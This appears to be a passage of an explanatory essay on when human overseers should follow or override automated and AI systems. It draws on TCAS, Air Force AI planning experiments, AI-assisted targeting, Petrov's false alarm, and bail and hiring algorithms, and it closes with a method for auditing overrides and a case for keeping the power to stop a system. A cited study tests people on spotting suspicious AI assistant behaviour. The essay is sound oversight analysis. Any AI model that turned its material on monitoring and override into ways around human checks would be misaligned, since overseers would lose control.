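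On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone and had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev and a descend instruction to the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

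The Tupolev would probably have avoided the collision by descending, as the controller instructed, if the Boeing had stayed level. Once the Boeing descended, the Tupolev would have avoided it by climbing, as TCAS instructed. They collided because the Tupolev followed the controller while the Boeing followed TCAS. The controller couldn't see the TCAS instructions, and the Tupolev's crew didn't know what the Boeing's crew had been told. German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory on what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagree.

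The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made the rule explicit in 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS stops directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

The main gain from the rule is that each crew can count on what the other will do. In most of the cases discussed so far, an overseer who rejects a right answer loses the benefit of that answer, but a pilot who does so may also steer into an aircraft whose crew has followed its half of the plan. The rule also saves the seconds that a crew would otherwise spend deciding whom to believe.

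In return, pilots give up the chance to correct some of TCAS's mistakes. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, and a false altitude report can make it direct one plane towards another. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts about aircraft that were not there, and some broke off their landings. An unnecessary go-around usually does little harm, but a false instruction in crowded airspace could do serious harm.

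A strict rule that pilots must follow TCAS can prevent more collisions than letting them use their own judgement, even if TCAS is sometimes wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a collision if nobody acted, and TCAS gives a fatally wrong instruction in one of them. Under the strict rule, there is one collision. Suppose that pilots using their own judgement would catch half of the wrong instructions but also override 2% of the right ones, and that a quarter of those overrides would end in a collision. The expected number of collisions then rises to about 5.5. Discretion would do better only if pilots overrode fewer than about one in 500 right instructions, which would be hard with only seconds to decide, perhaps at night.

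A rule like this needs a system that has been shown to perform well in the situations the rule covers, not just on average. It makes most sense when there is no time for a check, doing nothing is dangerous, and several people have to act on the same plan. Hurricane forecasting meets few of these conditions. Forecasters have hours to check a forecast, they can blend the models, and DeepMind's advantage differs between track and strength. A rule that they must always publish DeepMind's track would have lowered their average error in 2026, but would also have passed every jump in the Lowell forecasts on to people in Hawaii.

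The rule should also state its exceptions beforehand. Pilots need not follow TCAS if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it. Each exception covers a danger that TCAS does not assess properly and that a pilot can recognise from a separate instrument. The rule should not make an exception whenever the pilot disagrees, because that would bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Seeing the other aircraft is not enough to justify an exception either, since the lights a pilot sees may belong to a different plane.

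Under a strict rule, pilots can no longer correct the system's errors in flight, so more of that work falls to its developers. At Überlingen, TCAS never reversed its instructions, although the Tupolev was descending when it should have been climbing. The next version, 7.1, monitors whether an aircraft is complying and is better at reversing the instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

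## Deciding under fire: surprising recommendations in military command

The TCAS units on two aircraft work together to prevent a collision, but in war the enemy tries to make a system's advice fail. Military overseers are also often short of time, may never learn whether a decision was right, and can kill people by mistake.

These conditions weaken the evidence from a system's track record most. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, points out that a commander can train with a planning system many times, but never against the real enemy, who will adapt once the fighting starts. Exercises with a live opponent can also mislead. In the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a mentor to the opposing side in a US exercise lists limits on that side's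 "free play" that could have affected how evaluators judged the concepts being tested.

Confidence scores are less reliable in military command because calibrating them requires knowing which recommendations were right. A commander who follows a plan and wins doesn't find out whether another plan would have led to fewer deaths, and nobody tests a plan that the commander rejects. According to an analysis from the think tank CSIS, AI predictions also tend to get worse when data are sparse, as with nuclear war, or manipulated. An opponent can also create an unfamiliar case on purpose, as the adversary did against KataGo, so a case that was rare in the past may not stay rare.

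Consistency checks hold up better because they need no record and take little time. A second sensor that works differently from the first also holds up better. The decision determines how much of this checking an overseer can do.

| Decision | Cost of accepting a wrong output | Cost of refusing a right one | Time | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended plan | A failed mission and needless casualties | A lost advantage, perhaps a defeat | Minutes to days | Check the facts the plan depends on, simulate it, begin with a step that can be undone |
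| Nominated target | Dead civilians or friendly troops | An enemy who escapes or keeps firing | Seconds to days | Check the age of the intelligence, take a new image, use a separate source |
| Defensive warning | From a wasted interceptor to a nuclear war | A ship or city without protection | Seconds to minutes | Compare with another type of sensor, ask whether the attack is plausible, or follow a rule fixed in advance |

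### What the Air Force's planning experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested AI planning in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams build tools for part of the planning process, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, work through simulated problems.

DASH-2, an experiment in the summer of 2025, tested AI tools for choosing a weapon for a given target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans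 faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

Both statements can be true if the human staff made as many mistakes as the tools, but the official release gives no human error rate. Even at equal accuracy, the tools would give a commander more bad plans to weed out, because they produce so many plans overall. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, the rate the release gives for one algorithm, about 90 per problem would be invalid.

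DASH-3, held in September 2025, required whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft away from a damaged base. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools | Plans judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" in the release; not all of the AI's, according to Claude |
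| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Human staff 48%, best AI tool 97% |

If the DASH-3 rates held generally and errors were independent, a commander who replaced the AI's plan with the staff's without checking either would trade a viable plan for an unviable one about 50% of the time. The reverse would happen about 1.4% of the time.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several good reasons not to generalise like this. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, along with about 20 pages of new documents. One participant had only two years' training. The company with the 97% tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. Ohlund considered none of the tools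 ready for operational use. The 97% is also the rate for the best of several tools, while the 48% is typical human performance, and neither account gives the other tools' rates.

Officials disagree about how DASH-3 handled weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2. Ohlund told Henley that weather wasn't a primary focus, and Henley reports that people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* calls weather data a key focus, citing the commander of the squadron that hosted the experiment. Either way, the 97% is weak evidence that the tools would now avoid Claude's infrared mistake.

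The Air Force itself judged whether the plans were "viable and tactically valid". Neither account defines these words or states whether the judges knew which plans came from AI. According to a copy of the solicitation on BidNet Direct, the organisers meant to measure things including missed decisions, speed, errors and the operators' confidence. Nobody carried the plans out, so a viable plan was one that the evaluators believed would work. Evaluators can catch a plan that runs out of fuel this way, but they might well have rejected a military equivalent of move 37. DASH-3 is therefore evidence that AI can quickly write plans that experts accept, but we can learn little from it about plans they would refuse.

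In May 2026, the Air Force linked three AI tools. The first identified possible targets or problems, the second matched forces to them, and the third wrote courses of action. *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, in DefenseScoop, quotes a captain whose team handled five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way, and Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no error rates. Errors can add up across linked tools. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and any mistake spoils the plan, the plan is right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 73%.

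### Whether to follow a plan nobody can explain

In 1863, General Ulysses Grant proposed to take Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory without a supply line. General William Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and it worked. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) use this story to argue that commanders will have to act on AI plans they don't understand. They expect the most original plans to be the hardest to understand and don't think an AI's own explanations can solve this. A commander who insists on understanding every plan may then lose to an enemy who is willing to act without that understanding.

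Simpson makes a similar argument from move 37, which he calls an example of "unpredictable brilliance". An AI might recommend sending a tank into a town, where enemy infantry could easily destroy it. The AI may have detected that almost no infantry are there, and that a tank could reach a vital bridge before the enemy fortifies it. Simpson concludes that commanders have a duty to comply if the AI's plans achieve the objective better and at less risk, and their military knows this.

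It is very hard for a military to know whether an AI usually makes better decisions than its commanders. DeepMind could test AlphaGo over many games, with fixed rules, a fully visible board and a known score. War has none of these. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in the journal of the Marine Corps University, cites Robert McNamara's use of body counts as an example of the danger of reducing war to numbers. A system that maximised body counts could score very well on that measure while its side lost the war.

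Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, examined these limits in his book *I, Warbot*. A review in War on the Rocks concludes from it that militaries should use AI for tactics but not for strategy, because strategy needs creativity and intuition. The claim about creativity is less convincing now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof, and there is no comparable way to check a campaign plan. The distinction between tactics and strategy is still useful where it separates tasks that people can test repeatedly from those they can't. Even then, test results may not carry over to real operations. Simpson describes simulated dogfights that an AI won 5–0, partly through head-on gun attacks that human pilots avoid as too dangerous, and he leaves open how well this predicts real combat.

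Vicksburg is also weak evidence, because Hill and Blair chose a baffling plan that had succeeded. Sherman also knew Grant well, so he had more to go on than the plan itself. Commanders may come to trust AI with much less reason. According to the American Go E-Journal, RAND workshops in 2017 warned of "potentially unjustified trust" in AI advice about nuclear war. In DASH-3, the operators' trust rose as they used the tools, although they never saw a plan tried against a real enemy.

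Simpson argues that a commander facing a surprising plan can go only by the system's general reliability, because the plan contradicts accepted military principles. This seems too strong. In his example, the commander may be unable to judge the tactics but can send a drone to look for infantry. If the drone finds them, the plan loses its main justification. If it doesn't, they may be hiding, so the commander should ask how often a drone would miss them. The infrared error in DASH-2 can be checked in the same way, because comparing a weapon's requirements with the forecast is far easier than writing a plan.

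Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs work on each problem. A plan would reach the commander only if the AIs agreed, just as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations of their aim agree. Disagreement would call for human scrutiny. However, the correct method for calculating artillery aim is known. AI planners may share errors, and an enemy who plants false information in a common intelligence feed can fool them all. Requiring agreement could also filter out the best ideas. If only the strongest of three systems finds an unorthodox plan, the disagreement sends it to a person who still has to decide which system to trust.

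Commanders can also check a surprising recommendation by simulating it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes US Army research on adding simulation to command software, which currently doesn't let commanders explore courses of action during live operations. To be useful, the simulation should let the enemy respond in ways the planning system did not predict. Commanders should put on hold any plan that wins only if the enemy makes one particular move, however good its average result.

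### Refusing force and using it against advice

Where a wrongful killing is much worse than a missed target, the cost threshold supports letting a person refuse on slight doubt to strike a target the system nominates, but requiring strong evidence before they strike one it has rejected.

Suppose striking a false target is 20 times as bad as missing a real one. A strike then makes sense only if the odds that the target is real are better than 20 to 1. Suppose also that the system is right about 97% of the targets it nominates and 90% of those it rejects. The odds that a nominated target is real are about 32 to 1, so a new fact that is a little over 1.6 times as likely to turn up at a false target as at a real one is enough to stop the strike. The odds for a rejected target are 1 to 9, so an officer who wants to strike it anyway needs evidence more than 180 times as likely to turn up at a real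 target as at a false one. The same asymmetry would apply to nominations from a human analyst, because it comes mainly from how much worse one error is than the other.

Letting any one reviewer stop a strike also blocks more strikes on genuine targets. If each of five reviewers wrongly refuses 5% of genuine targets, independently of the others, together they refuse about 23%. If each also catches half of the false targets independently, together they catch about 97%. Reviewers who all look at the same screen would catch fewer false targets. An enemy who learns that slight doubt stops a strike can also create doubt easily, for instance by parking a missile launcher beside a clinic. When the target is unlikely to move, holding the strike and taking a new image is often better than a final refusal.

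Refusing to use force can also get people killed. If a unit under fire calls for help, a missed target may lead to as many deaths as a mistaken strike, which makes slight doubt a poor reason to refuse. The rule should therefore depend on who each mistake would harm, not just on whether the decision is to use force.

Fear of blame can discourage commanders from refusing an AI's advice on slight doubt. Simpson argues that a commander who uses an approved system as instructed should not be blamed for a bad result, and that responsibility should move to the institutions that approved the system. But if commanders are still blamed when refusing its advice turns out badly, accepting the advice is safer for their careers. A military that wants them to refuse on slight doubt has to protect them when the doubt proves unfounded.

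During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. AI's role is still disputed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system US forces used for targeting in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the intelligence was out of date, a second system reading the same records would probably have repeated the mistake, and a recent image of the site would have been a better check. Newsweek also reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have 86 seconds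 for each.

### Warnings that leave seconds or minutes

With defensive warnings, ignoring a real threat is often worse than responding to a false one. Simpson describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that engages incoming missiles between 5.5 and 1.5 kilometres away, either on its own or with an operator's approval. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that zone in about 13 seconds. If failing to fire at a real missile is 20 times as bad as firing at nothing, the operator should fire even at odds of 1 to 10 that the threat is real. A nearby airliner would make a mistaken shot far worse. The operator has no time to weigh this during an attack, so the crew has to decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic and where it may fire. Simpson imagines a future version that engages 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button, formally approving every shot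 but deciding almost nothing.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when its computers reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert went to the general staff automatically, and that Petrov decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, that the alarm was false.

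His main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not just five, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. But the radar could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first and grew stronger as time passed. A lack of detections also means little unless the sensor is working. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) cites an estimate that Russia's ageing warning satellites could by then operate for at most 17 hours a day.

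Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to an account on armscontrol.ru, the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the Sun were in line at that moment, and high clouds above Malmstrom may have reflected the light. The later launch warnings were hardly independent confirmation of the first, because they came from the same satellite observing the same clouds.

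Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was one in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 100. An alarm would then mean about a 1% chance of a real attack. If a false alarm was also 20 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, that chance would fall to about 0.05%.

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war when he dismissed the alarm. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a site on Russia's arsenal, argues that Soviet forces were not set up to launch on a warning alone, although many accounts assume they were. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and the site says the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, accepting the alarm would have been less catastrophic than the popular story suggests. Dismissing a real alarm would also have done less harm, because the Soviet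 Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Petrov couldn't know how his superiors would react, and the site still praises his decision.

Petrov's one correct call is little evidence that human judgement can be trusted with such warnings. After a single success in a single case, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. False alarms were also common, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time without using any judgement. Nobody tested Petrov on a real attack, and an enemy who knew that officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could have started with a small attack.

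Judging by plausibility can also fail when a false alarm looks realistic. The National Security Archive recounts that in November 1979, a military exercise tape loaded by mistake into an American warning computer caused a false alarm. Such a tape is presumably meant to resemble a real attack, so asking whether the attack made sense might not have exposed the error. A second type of sensor, however, would have had no missiles to detect. Another document in the archive describes an American alarm before Petrov's in which radar and satellite reports showed that there was no strike.

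## Measuring whether overrides help

Petrov's one correct call is not enough to tell whether he judged alarms well in general. Assessing any overseer's judgment requires a record of many disagreements with the system, including those in which the overseer deferred, and of which side was right in each.

Signal detection theory turns such a record into two measures. Discrimination is the overseer's ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Bias is their readiness to accept outputs regardless of quality. An overseer who accepts everything and one who rejects everything have opposite biases, but neither discriminates between right and wrong outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

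### How an overseer can catch most errors and still do harm

Suppose an overseer and a system disagree on 500 two-way choices, and the system is wrong in 20 of them.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| System right | 48 | 432 | 480 |

This overseer catches 70% of the errors and accepts 90% of the right outputs. Following the system every time would lead to 20 mistakes, but the overseer's decisions lead to 54 (6 missed errors and 48 unnecessary overrides). If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the overrides do more harm than good. They would be worthwhile if following a wrong output did more than 3.4 times as much harm as overriding a right one (48 unnecessary overrides divided by 14 caught errors). If the harms were equal, the same overseer would help only if the system were wrong in more than one in eight disagreements.

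Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the usual formulas for the two measures. If the overseer accepts a share R of right outputs and a share W of wrong ones, discrimination is

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

and bias is

c = −½[z(R) + z(W)].

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(30%) is −0.52. The overseer in the example has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of −0.38. A negative c means the overseer tends to accept. By the same formula, the intensive-care doctors who stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones had a d′ of about 1.5.

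A better bias would stop this overseer from doing harm, but its overrides still wouldn't help much. With a d′ of 1.81 and errors in only 4% of disagreements, overriding only on very strong evidence leaves the fewest mistakes. The overseer would then catch about 4 of the 20 errors and override about 2 right outputs, leaving 18 mistakes instead of 20. The overseer would have to get better at telling errors from right outputs to gain much more.

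The record gives only a rough idea of the catch rate because it contains just 20 errors. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. Halving it would take 80 errors, which at this error rate means 2,000 disagreements. It can take far fewer disagreements to tell whether the overrides help. If all mistakes count equally, this overseer added 34 mistakes, with a standard error of only about 7.

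### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In bail decisions, as in war, the outcome of the option not taken is usually unknown. Court records can show that a judge mistakenly released someone who then fled, but not that a judge mistakenly jailed someone who would have returned to court.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large US mid-Atlantic city. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

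A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. But the judge had jailed some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Assuming that all of them would have behaved well, or that all would have behaved badly, gives almost useless bounds, with between 0% and 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

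Defendants faced whichever judge was on shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the rate for the whole group, including people whom some judges had jailed. They did this for each risk score.

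By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but that figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the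 other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A court can't easily limit overrides to the good judges, because even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues consider most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. Of the background characteristics they examined, only past work in law enforcement clearly predicted performance, and judges with that background performed worse.

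The method depends on extending the line correctly and on judges aiming only to prevent misconduct, the only aim the law allows them. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results, as did other definitions of misconduct, including one that counted only violent crime.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Employers face the same problem, because they don't see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which matters to these firms because half of new workers left within about three months.

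The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants, since a manager whose applicants were all rated green couldn't make any. The average rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The comparison covers 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

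To estimate how rejected applicants would have done, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people who were passed over by a manager one month and hired later. Among these later hires, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this difference could be due to chance. Later hires are an imperfect stand-in for rejected applicants, because people who are still available and get hired months later may differ from those who are never hired.

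Some apparent exceptions may not have been overrides. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks the same as one who ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, but there was no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour.

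In one of the two studies, hiring managers who made more exceptions had worse results, but in the other, judges' override rates did not predict their performance. An organisation that evaluates its overseers by how often they override could therefore penalise good ones.

### What happened when people saw the AI's answers

In these field studies, people saw the recommendation before deciding, which may have affected their own judgement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing people an AI's answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used questions on general knowledge, science, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. For 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, some participants answered alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

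| | Answering alone | Shown two AI answers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (plausible range −2.2 to +12.7) |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 |

People with AI help did about as well as the AI alone, which scored 37.7%. Nearly all the clear improvement came from adopting correct answers. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not much better at spotting errors than if they had ignored what the suggestions said. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

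The small gain where the AI was wrong may be real, since the range includes improvements of up to 13 points. People working alone got fewer than one in five of those questions right. Across all questions, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time, so perfect overrides could have added at most 8.9 points. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's by their stated confidence added 0.4 points. The study used one small model and participants who were not experts. Specialists might find more of the errors in their own field.

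### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues simulated a different arrangement. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer breaks the tie. The simulation used 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest.

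The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference came from how each arrangement dealt with disagreements:

| When the AI and the first person disagree | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown the advice ends up correct | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker is correct | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.4 for people with advice and 0.5 for tie-breakers, so both groups discriminated poorly between right and wrong AI answers. The groups differed mainly in bias. People with advice were reluctant to give up their answer (c of about +0.6), while tie-breakers, who had no answer of their own, leaned toward the AI's (c of about −0.3).

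Leaning toward the AI improved accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements. In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the person in 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People with advice would get about 17 or 18 of the 34 right, and tie-breakers about 21. Always following the AI would also get 21 right. So on average, the tie-breakers made up for people's tendency to stick with their own answers too often, but added little beyond that.

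Whether a tie-breaker improves on the AI depends on how accurate everyone is. If both people have accuracy h, the AI has accuracy a and all errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

The next table uses this formula and assumes the average acceptance rates above for people with advice. The first and last rows use the accuracies from two of the datasets, in which people judged whether book reviews were positive and whether hotel reviews were fake.

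| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI advice | With tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | 93% |
| 99% | 80% | 87% | 96% |
| 87% | 51% | 64% | 69% |

The tie-breaker is most useful when people and the AI are about equally good. It beats the AI alone only if the square of one person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. If each person is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the AI's odds must be below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy below about 94%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, two people who agree will outvote it too often, and following the AI alone is better than either arrangement. Real errors also overlap, so the tie-breaker probably helps less than the table suggests.

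When the AI is much more accurate, advice can beat a tie-breaker if people accept enough of it. In the hotel study, people guessed at little better than chance, so tie-breakers were nearly useless. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its accuracy did about 6 points better than the tie-breaker arrangement, and they could have done even better by always accepting the AI's answer. Tie-breakers also take time, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In practice, a tie-breaker would know about the disagreement, which might affect their answer.

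### Auditing an overseer's overrides

An organisation can use these findings to check whether its own overseers help:

1. Have the overseer record an answer, and how confident they are, before they see the system's. Otherwise nobody can tell later which outputs they would have got wrong alone. If this takes too long, a random sample of cases is enough.
2. Log every disagreement, including those in which the overseer accepted the output. For each override, record the reason and any fact the system lacked. If overrides based on missing facts turn out well and those based on a feeling turn out badly, the organisation can allow only the first kind.
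3. Mix in test cases with known answers, and make sure nobody acts on them. A hundred planted errors would bring the standard error of the catch rate down from 10 points to under 5. The tests should include outputs that look wrong but are right, or overseers will score well by rejecting anything strange. Xu and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into their tests of suspicious AI behaviour for a similar reason. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and overseers who meet many planted errors may start to override more, so bias is best measured on real cases.
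4. Follow up the outcomes by a date set in advance. If the outcome of the rejected option stays hidden, assign cases to overseers at random and compare their results. Where either option would be acceptable, the organisation can also follow the system in a random share of the disputes.
5. Compare the overseer's results with what would have happened if everyone had followed the system, weighting each kind of mistake by its cost. Count an override as a success only if the overseer's replacement was right.

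If the overrides don't help, the organisation can narrow overseers' power to override before removing it. It might let them override only in the kinds of cases they have handled well, require a second person to agree, or let them hold an output but not replace it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, but warn that limits could demoralise managers and would stop those with useful private information from acting on it. Before anyone restricts an overseer, that person's record should cover enough cases to rule out bad luck.

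Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge, besides accuracy. A judge can be held responsible for a decision, unlike a risk score, although having a score may weaken that responsibility. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more often in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the recommendation shielding judges from blame if the decision went wrong. Public scrutiny also affects how judges use recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. An organisation that wants overseers to take responsibility has to decide beforehand who answers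 for an accepted AI output that turns out to be wrong.

Fairness also needs its own measure, separate from accuracy. In the bail study, about a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk at more similar rates than the algorithm did. Some judges who were less accurate than the algorithm may therefore still have been fairer.

An organisation that stops letting overseers replace individual outputs should still keep the power to stop the system. An audit of five hundred disagreements may not include a single malfunction, so it can't show how much being able to stop the system is worth.
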